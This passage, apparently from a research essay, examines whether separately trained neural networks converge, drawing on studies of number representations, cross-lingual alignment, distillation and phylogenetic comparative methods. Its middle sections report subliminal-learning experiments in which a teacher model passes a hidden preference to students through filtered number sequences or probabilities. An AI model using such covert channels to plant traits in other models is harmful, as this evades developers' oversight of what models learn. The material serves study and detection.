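If A is 5 and B is 0.03, every number ending in 4 lies between 20 and 23, and every number ending in 5 lies between 25 and 28. The ten groups form separate bands, so a linear classifier can read the last digit perfectly. If B is 31 instead, 40 is at 124, 37 is at 128 and 41 is at 129. Numbers with different endings are mixed together along the whole line. A linear classifier can only cut the line into ten stretches and assign one digit to each, so it gets about 11% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

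In both cases, the average position of the numbers ending in 5 is exactly 5 units above that of the numbers ending in 4. The power at period 10 is therefore the same, although the last digit is easy to read in one case and nearly impossible to read in the other. Similarly, the LSTM's embeddings contain the periodic signal, but numbers with the same last digit vary so much along the directions that carry it that the groups overlap. The LSTM's embeddings are about a hundred times worse than the transformer's by a standard measure of how well a linear probe can separate groups.

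This is a problem for studies that found spikes and concluded that a model had learned to represent remainders. A spike shows that the group averages differ, but they also differ in a list of word counts.

### What the readable remainders depend on

Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer under different conditions to find out which properties of the text produce readable remainders. In some runs they changed the numbers in the text, and in others they kept the text unchanged but limited which tokens could influence each other.

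| Change | What the network can no longer learn from | κ at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.4 |
| No more than eight numbers can interact | Some links between numbers | 77.2 |
| No more than two numbers can interact | Most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| Each number is cut off from all others | All links between numbers | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens instead of 1,024 | Distant context | 72.0 |
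| Context of 2 tokens | Everything but the neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Number sequences come from other documents | Links between numbers and the words around them | 28.8 |
| Random numbers, drawn at their usual frequencies | Everything except how common each number is | Chance |

The spikes remained after all of these changes, including the last, so they require only the frequencies. The readable remainders depend on several sources of information and weaken gradually as each is removed. Neither links between numbers nor links between numbers and words account for them on their own.

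Architecture also matters. A smaller LSTM with four layers did no better than the original with twelve. But adding residual connections, which carry each layer's input forward unchanged, raised the LSTM's κ to 85 at period 2 and 39 at period 10. Transformers also have these connections, so some of the apparent agreement between different designs may come from this shared component. The optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) had a smaller effect. The transformer scored 85.4 with the Muon optimizer and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

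Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the tokenizer split them into groups of three. To add 123,456 and 700,800, the network must compute 456 + 800 = 1,256, write 256 and carry the 1. Each output token is therefore the remainder when a sum is divided by 1,000, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. With either optimizer, these networks developed spikes and almost perfectly readable remainders at those periods.

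When each number and each sum fit in a single token, the networks never had to compute such a remainder. What they learned varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes performed near chance. The base of the numerals also mattered, as remainders for 3, 5 and 15 were readable in networks that learned addition in base 15, but none were readable in those that learned it in base 16.

### Which likeness counts as convergence?

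Fu and colleagues call both the spikes and the readable remainders "convergent evolution", arguing that different systems responded to the same constraints. The term fits the spikes less well, because they are already in the word counts before any network has trained, and any method that records how common each number is will reproduce them. Finding them in twenty models is mostly evidence that all twenty learned from text by people who favor round numbers.

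The readable remainders are a better candidate for convergence. They aren't in the counts, so each network had to learn them from the relations between numbers and their context. Transformers, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 all learned them despite processing text differently, as did networks trained on long addition with no prose in their training data. By the definition used here, separately trained networks that develop readable remainders have converged.

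But the periods they converged on are specific to decimal text. In the controlled comparison, all the networks had the same corpus and tokenizer. The large public models that Fu and colleagues probed, of up to 671 billion parameters, have different histories, but they also learned from people who write numbers in base ten. The base-15 result suggests that text from a society that counts differently would produce different periods. The claim that networks converge on readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10 should therefore be limited to networks that learn from decimal numerals. It matters little here whether training data is an ancestor or an environment, because the periods come from the text in both cases.

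### Most alignment appears early

Networks may become alike because a hard task has few good solutions, in which case their similarity should keep growing as they get better at the task. If the similarity comes instead from training similar architectures on the same data, most of it could appear well before the networks perform well on any task.

Kapoor and colleagues tested this by following pairs of image networks with different seeds through training on ImageNet. After each of the first ten epochs (passes through the training data), they rotated one network's representations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measured the correlation. Most of the alignment appeared by the end of the first epoch, long before accuracy peaked. The pattern was the same for networks that learned without labels, so it doesn't depend on sharing a list of categories. In Pythia language models, alignment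 peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens and then stayed level or fell slightly, although the models kept improving at prediction up to 300 billion tokens.

They conclude that most of the alignment comes from shared input statistics and architecture, rather than the final solution to the task. Architecture alone can't explain it, because untrained networks were much less alike. Training raised the average alignment by 145% in the first half of the layers and by 494% in the second half.

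This result needs caution because ImageNet has more than a million training pictures, so a network has already learned a great deal after one epoch, and the team didn't measure what happened within it. They also acknowledge that their scores may miss later changes that matter for the task. Individual features can follow a different schedule from the average. In Fu and colleagues' transformer, for example, remainders became smoothly more readable throughout training. The two networks in each comparison also learned from the same data, so timing can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture.

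In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues showed the ImageNet networks 17 sets of unusual pictures, such as photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. The early layers stayed about as well aligned as before, but the later layers diverged, especially on the sets where the networks made the most mistakes. Much of the agreement in later layers therefore holds only for pictures like the ones both networks had trained on. This would be expected if the shared data had produced the agreement, since nothing in training forced the two networks to agree about other kinds of pictures.

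### Models that learned different languages

A stricter test compares networks trained on entirely different documents. Using different languages is a convenient way to do this, because a model trained only on Finnish and one trained only on Thai are very unlikely to share any training sentences. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that BERT models trained on separate languages had similar representations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea much further.

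Zhou and colleagues took most of their models from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), a collection that covers 350 languages. Each Goldfish model is a small transformer trained on text in one language, with its own tokenizer. They used nine of the largest, each with 125 million parameters and about a gigabyte of training text, which gives 36 pairs of languages. They gave both models in a pair the same sentences, each model in its own language, and compared the last layers using CKA.

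On a set of translated sentences called FLORES, the average CKA was 0.78. Shuffling one side so that the sentences no longer corresponded lowered it to 0.17, and each of the 36 pairs scored higher with the correct translations than with shuffled ones. Related languages were more similar, with 0.82 for English and German against 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Similarity also rose steadily as the amount of training text increased from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

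A high CKA shows that two arrangements are similar but doesn't provide a way to get from one to the other. For that, Zhou and colleagues looked for a rotation. If X holds one model's representations of several thousand sentences and Y holds the other model's representations of the translations, they chose the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition on W lets it rotate or reflect the representations but not stretch or bend them, so it can't make the models look alike by distorting one to fit the other. They then tested W on held-out sentences. After rotation, a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language was the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without rotation. More flexible maps, which can stretch the representations, scored only about 81%.

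The most demanding experiment tests whether one model can use another's activity. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and recorded its activity at the country's name. They then gave the German model the same kind of prompt about another country and replaced the German model's activity at that country's name with the rotated activity from the English model. If the two models represent countries in the same way, the German model should now be more likely to answer "Paris".

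In English-to-German tests, replacements from the English model raised the probability of the capital the English prompt called for, such as Paris, in 85% of cases. Replacements from the German model itself did so in 98% of cases, and random noise in about 50%. Across five target languages, the rate for replacements from the English model ranged from 66% to 85%. The result is more impressive because the rotation came from whole sentences on other subjects and was not adjusted for this task.

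A case counts as a success if the probability of the donor's capital rises at all, even if another answer remains more likely. This is weaker than flipping the model's prediction, which is how the paper describes the result. The team also chose the starting layer for the replacement separately for each language, picking one that worked well. With a fixed starting layer, the figure for German was about 80%, so that choice made little difference.

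### What the monolingual models still share

The Goldfish models have the same architecture and training recipe, which may explain some of their similarity. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the CKA comparison with five larger models from different research groups: Pythia in English, Zh-Pythia in Chinese, Tucano in Portuguese, Bielik in Polish and Minerva in Italian. They describe these models as "sharing nothing but the objective of modelling text". The average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling.

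That claim is too strong. All five are transformers, and Pythia and Zh-Pythia have the same design and size. Minerva isn't monolingual. Riccardo Orlando and colleagues reported in 2024 that half of its training text was English. Bielik has 28 layers, 12 attention heads and a width of 1,536, the same as Alibaba's multilingual Qwen2.5-1.5B, so its developers may have started from Qwen's weights. Anyone could check this with the independence test for weights. The finding doesn't depend on either model, because the three pairs that remain without Bielik and Minerva have an average CKA of 0.74.

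The comparison of the five models covers only their last layers, and other evidence suggests that the middle layers depend more on design. Between Goldfish models, rotation worked best in the middle layers, where it matched up to 99% of translations for some pairs. But when Zhou and colleagues compared the English Goldfish model with Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers but a different tokenizer, training set and recipe, similarity was lowest in the middle. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) found the same pattern in five language models from four organisations. Rotations aligned their last layers well, matching the right sentence 91% to 93% of the time, but failed in the middle layers and on mathematical notation. Those models probably shared much of their training text, so the study doesn't test separate data, but it suggests that the Goldfish models' close agreement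 in the middle comes partly from their common recipe.

The harder problem is that texts in two languages can have the same content. Zhou and colleagues checked the training sets for stray text in the wrong language, and at most 0.1% of the lines in the eight non-English sets of the main analysis were English. That rules out stray English text as an explanation, but the check would not detect a French translation of an English page. The sources of the Goldfish training sets include Wikipedia, where editors often translate articles between languages. Other sources are translations of the Bible, text from the translation project No Language Left Behind, and Tatoeba, a collection of sentences with their translations. An English model and a French model may therefore have learned from the same text in different languages.

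Zhou and colleagues also used Tatoeba for testing, so some test sentences may have been in the training data. FLORES is safer because Chang and colleagues kept it out of the training data. The CKA scores on the two sets are close (0.75 and 0.78), which suggests that memorised test sentences did not produce the result.

To find out how much the translations contributed, someone could train new Goldfish models on text without Wikipedia, the Bible or known translations, and measure how far the CKA falls from 0.78. If it barely fell, the similarity would have to come from something broader, such as what people everywhere write about, how languages work, or the world itself. Comparing languages can't separate these three explanations, because people wrote all of the text.

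## Test the effect of distillation

Some of the text used to train models now comes from other models, so two networks can become similar even if no weights were copied between them. Distillation adjusts a student model's weights until it answers much as its teacher does. The independence test does not detect this connection if the two models started from separately drawn random weights.

To detect distillation, investigators check whether the student's text reproduces patterns typical of the teacher's. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026), students of several known teachers tended to reproduce their own teacher's typical sentence patterns. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a test that uses a watermark, a slight statistical bias towards certain tokens in the teacher's text. A student fine-tuned on 40,000 watermarked passages picked up the bias,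 even though its architecture differed from the teacher's. The detector also flagged students of an unwatermarked teacher slightly more often than its intended false-positive rate of 1%, so this kind of test needs control students.

Researchers can also use control students to measure how much distillation adds to a student's similarity to its teacher. They can train two students with the same starting weights and prompts, one on the teacher's answers and the other on answers from another source. Any extra similarity to the teacher in the first student must have come through the teacher's answers.

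### Sampled text and full probabilities

A student can train on a teacher's text or on its probabilities. The teacher generates text by sampling one token y at a time from its probabilities p. The student trains on this text as it would on any document, with the loss −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gives to that token. Someone with fuller access to the teacher can instead train the student on all of p by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. Fehlauer and colleagues used the same measure to compare seeds. Averaged over many samples, −log q(y) equals this divergence plus a constant, so both methods train the student towards q = p.

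Text is a much noisier signal than the teacher's full probabilities, though. Suppose a bias raises the teacher's probability of writing a certain number from 1.0% to 1.2%. In 10,000 draws, the number would appear about 120 times instead of 100, and chance alone moves such a count by about 10 either way. A student that receives the full probabilities gets the 1.2% directly from the first example.

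Full probabilities also contain information about words the teacher didn't write. A teacher that favors bears may give "bear" a higher probability in thousands of places where it writes something else. Deleting every mention of bears from the text does not change those probabilities.

### Do students copy mechanisms or only outputs?

Even outputs transfer less completely than the word "distillation" suggests. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared students with two controls, using more than 4,000 models trained on images, sounds and text. One control had the teacher's starting weights but trained independently, with the data in another order. The other went through the same distillation procedure, but with equal probabilities for every class instead of the teacher's probabilities. Distillation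 often made students only marginally more like the teacher than the controls were. The equal-probability control frequently had the best accuracy, so an improvement in accuracy is poor evidence that anything passed from the teacher.

Where transfer was clear, agreement with the teacher rose most on the examples that the teacher got wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, but it is useful for tracing descent, since scholars also use shared mistakes to work out which manuscripts are related. Some of the skew may arise because agreement on those examples had more room to rise. If a control already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the examples the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, distillation can raise the first figure by at most 5 points and the second by at most 60.

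A student depends more on its teacher when it has less training data. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained students on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. With all the pictures, distillation raised accuracy by about 2 points over training on ordinary labels. With a tenth of them, it raised accuracy by about 25 points, from 35% to 61%. Merely softening the labels added less than half a point, so the teacher's probabilities must have carried real information. Distillation also made students' internal representations more like the teacher's in image tasks, but often less like them in language tasks.

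Models distilled from reasoning models seem to copy the form of the teacher's work more than its method. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), the students' outputs were about 2.4 times as long as before distillation, regardless of the problem's difficulty. Their overall distribution of effort matched the teacher's, but their longest outputs were often on different problems from the teacher's, with an average correlation of only 0.32.

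Few studies have traced individual circuits from teacher to student. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared the twelve-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer student, DistilGPT-2, on two tasks. The first uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 preferred the right name 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. No part of the student performed the function of the teacher's circuit. The second task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17", which need a later year. The student did nearly as well as the teacher on this task (87.3% against 94.0%). An attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in the student's layer 4 behaved much like its counterpart in the teacher's layer 9, with an average correlation of 0.945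 between their attention patterns.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the year circuit into a shallower network. Copied weights are a simpler explanation. Hugging Face initialized DistilGPT-2 with copies of alternate layers of GPT-2. The company's published script copies layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, which would make the student's layer 4 a copy of the teacher's layer 9. The two matching heads also have the same number within their layers. This number is arbitrary, like the order of hidden units, so the student could not have learned it from the teacher's outputs. Distillation probably preserved a head that was there from the start. The name circuit, however, relied partly on layers 8 and 10, which the script does not copy.

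In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) studied the same pair and two others: BERT with DistilBERT, and Llama 3.1-8B with a smaller Minitron model. The students dropped some of the teachers' components, merged others and relied more heavily on those that remained. But DistilBERT also began with copied layers, and Minitron is a pruned Llama, so all three comparisons mix distillation with inherited weights. To separate the two effects, someone could train two six-layer students on GPT-2's outputs from different random starts, train a third on ordinary text, and check whether the teacher's heads reappear only in the two distilled students.

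High internal similarity after distillation can be misleading because the models may already have been similar. In *Latent-MOPD* (2026), a student and three teachers from one model family had an average CKA of about 0.99 across most layers before distillation began. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) adds a training objective that rewards a student for matching the teacher's components as well as its outputs. With that objective, the student's circuits would count as inherited even if its weights were initialized randomly.

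### The number-sequence experiment

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can acquire a trait from text that appears unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student named owls far more often than before.

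In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with cats. Students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, against 8% for the original model. Students of a cat-hating teacher did so in 39%. The students evidently picked up the topic of cats, but not always the teacher's attitude to them.

The effect mostly disappeared when Cloud and colleagues used different base models for teacher and student. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to an OpenAI developer, share their starting weights. These results suggested that subliminal learning might be a test of shared ancestry, since a model's numbers seemed to influence only related models.

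### Why a shared start helps

Cloud and colleagues supported this idea with a mathematical argument. Let θ₀ be the starting weights of both models, and let θ₀ + δ be the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. Let z be the outputs that the student will learn to match, such as the scores for different numbers. If δ is small, the teacher's outputs are approximately

z(θ₀ + δ) ≈ z(θ₀) + Jδ

where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. The student reduces half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. Its first gradient step, with step size η, is

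Δ = η · Jᵀ[z(θ₀ + δ) − z(θ₀)] ≈ η · JᵀJδ

To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, take the dot product of this step with δ:

δ · Δ ≈ η · ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so to this approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs. If the teacher acquired the trait through a small gradient step, δ points in the direction that best improves the trait, so the student's step towards the teacher improves it too.

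Suppose a model has two weights, a visible output of w₁ + 2w₂, and a trait score of w₁ + w₂. The teacher's gradient step adds 1 to each weight, which raises its trait score by 2 and its visible output by 3. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by 0.1 × 3 × (1, 2) = (0.3, 0.6). The student's trait score rises by 0.9, although it trained only on the visible output.

Now suppose the student started from different weights than the teacher, and its visible output is w₁ − 2w₂. The same signal changes its weights by (0.3, −0.6), so its trait score falls by 0.3. When the starting weights differ, the teacher's J and the student's J differ too, and their product can raise or lower the trait score. The student also has to close a gap between its outputs and the teacher's that existed before the teacher had any trait.

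The argument's guarantee covers only one small step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, point out that later steps begin from new weights, where J has changed. They also found that sharing starting weights is not enough to pass on a trait if the outputs the student sees barely reflect it. They trained teacher networks to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students with the same starting weights to match only the teachers' outputs for handwritten digits. A narrow conventional student picked up about 41% of its teacher's confusion, but convolutional students picked up almost none.

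Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts through training. Their teachers learned to recognise digits. Students with the same starting weights saw only random noise, and learned to match three extra teacher outputs that stood for no digit. The students classified 55% of digits correctly, where guessing gives 10%. At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, but in a network with about 270,000 weights, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. When they removed the helpful component from every step that had one, accuracy fell to 10% while the students matched the three extra outputs just as well, so the small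 alignment had caused the transfer.

### Which shared properties matter?

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported a much larger test with small base models. They fine-tuned teachers to complete phrases such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number sequences. Control students learned from sequences generated by the same model without the preference. Tang and colleagues varied the training settings widely and counted the runs in which the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did. The gains below are percentage-point increases over the matched control in those runs only.

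| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain | 95th percentile of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Pythia: same start, other data order | 47% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia: other start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Pythia: other start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| OLMo: same start, other corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
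| OLMo: other start, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| OLMo: other start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Pythia: different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo: different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

If the numbers carried no trace of the preference, the share of runs above every control would rarely exceed 2% to 6%. Transfer therefore occurred in every condition, so none of the shared properties is necessary for it. Transfer between different models was usually weak, but there were exceptions, including one Pythia run with a different start and data order in which the animal's probability rose by 61 percentage points.

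In Pythia, a shared start clearly helped, while a shared data order made little difference. In OLMo, a shared corpus helped more than a shared start, and models with the same start but different corpora did no better than models that shared neither. These results would fit together if a shared start helps mainly when the models also learn from the same corpus, as all the Pythia models here did. After training on different text, the models may have moved too far from their common start for it to matter. Tang and colleagues did not test this directly, and the percentages depend on which training settings they tried. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

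Some of the signal lay simply in how often the teacher chose particular numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently, at the frequencies with which the teacher chose its first number. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its replies sharply reduced transfer in a larger model, so the signal in that model must have depended more on the order of the numbers.

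The pattern was different when students wrote ordinary text and trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Preferences passed between models with different starting weights and training corpora, and pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Preferences also passed in 26 of 30 pairings of models that differed in size or family. But the teacher's probabilities included its raised probability for the preferred animal's name. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names sharply reduced transfer within Pythia-160M and left almost none from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore have been ordinary copying of visible probabilities.

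### Similar token geometry in separate models

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, June 2026) proposes that a trait can also pass between unrelated models if both arrange their vocabulary in similar ways. A language model has a vector W for each token, and scores a possible next token by the dot product h · W, where h is the model's final internal state. Pythia-410M represents about 50,000 tokens in only 1,024 dimensions, so many tokens have to share directions. The vectors for related words, such as "owl" and "eagle", tend to lie close together.

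Suppose a student's vectors are (0.8, 0.6) for "owl" and (1, 0) for "eagle", and a teacher that favors owls also gives "eagle" a raised score. If training never includes "owl" but raises the student's score for "eagle" by 2, the smallest change to h that does this is adding (2, 0). The score for "owl" then rises by 1.6, which makes it about five times as likely relative to a token whose score stayed the same.

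Madl tested this by training students on a teacher's full probabilities with the favoured token removed. In Pythia-410M, that token's probability still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5. Removing the overlap between the token's vector and its neighbours' vectors brought the probability below 0.001, whereas a similar edit in random directions had no effect.

Transfer was no weaker when the student came from a separate pretraining run. It averaged 0.58 in RedPajama-INCITE-3B and 0.53 in a student built on the teacher's own base model. Madl also compared each token's 40 nearest neighbours in different models. For Pythia-410M and a sibling trained on deduplicated data, the two lists shared about 32 of their 40 tokens, or 66% of all the tokens on either list. The sibling may have started from the same random weights, since Madl calls it "same-seed" at one point, so RedPajama is the better comparison.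 Its figure was 68%.

If this explanation is right, transfer between Pythia and RedPajama was possible because the two models had already converged on similar arrangements of their tokens before the experiment, so one could respond to the other's probabilities. But the models also shared a tokenizer and learned from similar kinds of text, and either could have encouraged that convergence.

Token geometry doesn't explain every case. With number sequences, Madl found an average probability of only 0.017 for the hidden preference, and acknowledged that other signals may matter more there. In the digit experiment, transfer failed when teacher and student started from different weights. The extra outputs in that experiment have no vocabulary that separate networks could arrange in similar ways. A tendency to agree with users' false claims passed to students with the same base model even after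 Madl removed the relevant words and their neighbours from training, so it must have relied on other parts of the network.

Because related concepts overlap, researchers should also test for traits related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) used teachers and students with the same base model. In 75% of their evaluations, some other trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. Testing only for emerald would understate how much the student had inherited.

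### What transfer shows about kinship

Tang and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how well subliminal transfer works as a test of kinship. In Pythia, a run beat every control 97% of the time when teacher and student were the same model, and 19% of the time when they had different starts and data orders. A successful run therefore favours "same model" by about 5 to 1. A failed run favours different starts and data orders by 27 to 1, because runs failed 81% of the time in that case and 3% of the time with the same model. For OLMo models trained on different corpora, the success rate was 37% whether or not they had the same start, so a successful run doesn't help determine whether they did.

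These ratios apply only to the models and settings in that study. A large effect would be better evidence of a close relationship than a small one, but a researcher would need results from models known to be related and models known to be unrelated to interpret it. A failed transfer is also hard to interpret when the models are not identical, because some models transmit preferences well but acquire them poorly. For example, Pythia-160M passed a preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them.

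Whether two models are related is a separate question from whether a particular trait was inherited. If a student model prefers owls because it was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers owls, the preference is inherited even if the models had different starting weights, data and architectures.

### Distillation nobody planned

Developers often document their use of other models' outputs, even when they don't call it distillation. In 2023 Rohan Taori and colleagues made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna 1.5, which the independence test linked to Llama 2, was also trained on about 125,000 conversations shared online, mostly with ChatGPT. It therefore inherited weights from Llama 2 and a style of answering from ChatGPT, but the test could detect only the inherited weights.

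Distillation would make a student model share more of its teacher's mistakes and turns of phrase than other models of the same age do, especially on the subjects that the teacher's text covered. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) shows how narrow this similarity can be. A teacher had a deliberate fingerprint in its answers to school mathematics problems, and 50 of a student's 1,000 training examples were such answers. The fingerprint appeared in 57 of the student's 100 mathematics answers and in none of its 100 answers to general instructions. A comparison that used only general questions would have missed the connection.

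The effect of model-written pages in a web crawl is harder to detect, because the pages come from many teachers and can reach every developer who uses the crawl. They would make recent models more alike as a group without making any one pair stand out. A researcher could easily mistake this added similarity for convergence, especially since newer models also tend to be more capable. Older training datasets offer a partial check. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use, so chatbot text cannot explain why those models are alike.

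To test whether model-written text in training data makes models more alike, researchers could take an old crawl and replace 0%, 1%, 5% and 20% of it with text from one known teacher, then train students with several random seeds at each level. This would be a cleaner test than comparing models trained on old and new crawls, because people's own writing has changed too. If the students became more alike as the share rose, and the answers they newly agreed on matched the teacher's, the added text would be the cause. The results would also show how much model-written text a crawl can contain before it noticeably affects a comparison.

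## Count independent origins, not models

Experiments that vary one shared factor at a time need models trained for the purpose, but most claims about convergence are based on collections of existing models. A researcher must therefore decide how many separate pieces of evidence a collection contains. Anthropologists had the same problem in the nineteenth century.

### Galton's problem

In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), the anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the customs of about 350 peoples. In 53 of them, husbands avoided their wives' relatives. In just over thirty, parents took a name from their child, such as "father of Mary". If the two customs were unrelated, about four peoples should have had both, but Tylor found fourteen. He thought such overlaps could reveal causes that act on people everywhere.

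Francis Galton, in *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, objected that some of these peoples might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source. If the cases are independent and four are expected, fourteen or more would occur by chance about once in 13,000 times. But if the peoples came in groups of seven with identical customs, there would be only two independent cases, with 0.57 expected by chance, and two or more would occur about one time in nine.

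Felsenstein (1985) raised the same problem in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* for biologists who compare traits across species, such as brain size and body size. Eight species that form four pairs of close relatives provide little more than four independent data points. In his worst case, forty species fall into two groups of twenty and provide closer to three independent data points than forty.

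Choosing species at random doesn't make them independent. If two species each give rise to a hundred nearly identical ones, any fifty drawn from the two hundred represent at most two independent lineages. The same problem affects fifty models drawn at random from a site where most models descend from a few base models. Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that adapt to present conditions so quickly that ancestry leaves no trace. A chatbot's style of greeting may come close to this if the last stage of training determines it regardless of the base model.

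### Contrasts on a four-species tree

Felsenstein solved this by comparing differences between relatives instead of the species themselves. Two sister species began to differ only after they split, so the difference between them is independent of the difference within any other pair. *Independent Contrasts* (Lewis, 2024) works through an example with four species, in which A and B are sisters, as are C and D. Each species has a branch of length 1 back to its pair's ancestor, and each ancestor has a branch of length 10 back to the root.

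| Species | Trait X | Trait Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | −96 |
| B | 32 | −92 |
| C | 19 | 140 |
| D | 17 | 146 |

Across the four species, X and Y have a correlation of −0.97, with a p-value of 0.034. To take the tree into account:

1. Subtract B from A, and D from C.
2. Estimate each pair's ancestor. With equal branches this is the average, which gives (30, −94) and (18, 143).
3. Subtract one ancestor from the other.
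4. Divide each difference by the square root of the branch length separating the two sides, because traits that drift at random differ more the longer they have been apart.

| Contrast | Difference in X | Difference in Y | Length | Scaled X | Scaled Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −4 | −4 | 2 | −2.83 | −2.83 |
| C − D | 2 | −6 | 2 | 1.41 | −4.24 |
| Ancestor of A and B − ancestor of C and D | 12 | −237 | 21 | 2.62 | −51.72 |

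The last length is 21 instead of 20 because each ancestor is an estimate, and its uncertainty counts as an extra half unit of branch. The correlation of the scaled contrasts is

r = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²) = −133.4 ÷ √(16.86 × 2,700.7) ≈ −0.63

and the p-value rises to about 0.37. (Lewis gets −0.69 by first subtracting the average contrast. Measuring from zero is better because the order of subtraction is arbitrary.) Almost all the apparent relationship comes from one old split. Within the pairs, X and Y moved together once and in opposite directions once.

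### One event can look like many

Contrasts don't fully solve the problem. All living mammals make milk and have three bones in each middle ear, and no other animals have either trait. Each trait arose once, so thousands of mammal species provide only one independent instance of the traits occurring together. In 2015 Wayne Maddison and Richard FitzJohn showed that Mark Pagel's 1994 test, the standard one for linked yes-or-no traits, tends to find strong evidence of a link in cases like this.

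On a tree with 100 equal branches, two unrelated changes fall on the same branch about one time in a hundred, so the coincidence looks significant. But many traits distinguish mammals from other animals, so a researcher who picks any two of them will find the same coincidence.

*Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell, 2018) found that independent contrasts have a similar weakness. The paper simulated two unrelated traits in two groups of species and added one jump on the branch leading to one of the groups. The larger the jump, the more often the contrasts showed a significant relationship, because a single extreme contrast determined the result. The paper recommends also fitting a model in which one event changed both traits. *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters* (Boyko and Beaulieu) attributes the false correlations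 to unrealistic models of change, and proposes models in which unmeasured traits can alter how fast the measured ones evolve.

Suppose forty fine-tunes of one base model have a politeness direction and answer rude requests curtly, while forty fine-tunes of another base show neither trait. No correction for ancestry can make this more than a comparison of two bases. To find out whether the direction causes the curtness, a researcher could look for the same pairing in other bases. They could also remove the direction from one model and see whether its answers change, a kind of test biologists can rarely run.

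Researchers can often download a model's ancestors. If a base model lacks a feature that some of its descendants have, they can trace the descendants and count each point where the feature appears. Biologists have to infer such gains from living species, and Felsenstein warned that two parallel gains in sister lineages can look like a single gain in their ancestor.

### What sixteen models are worth

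For a trait measured on a scale, such as how strongly a model represents politeness, relatives are alike to a degree. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements that would give an equally precise average. If n measurements each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent measurements would give σ² ÷ n, so the effective sample size is

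n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, the result equals the number of models, and when ρ is 1, the result is 1. However many models there are, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 when ρ is 0.3.

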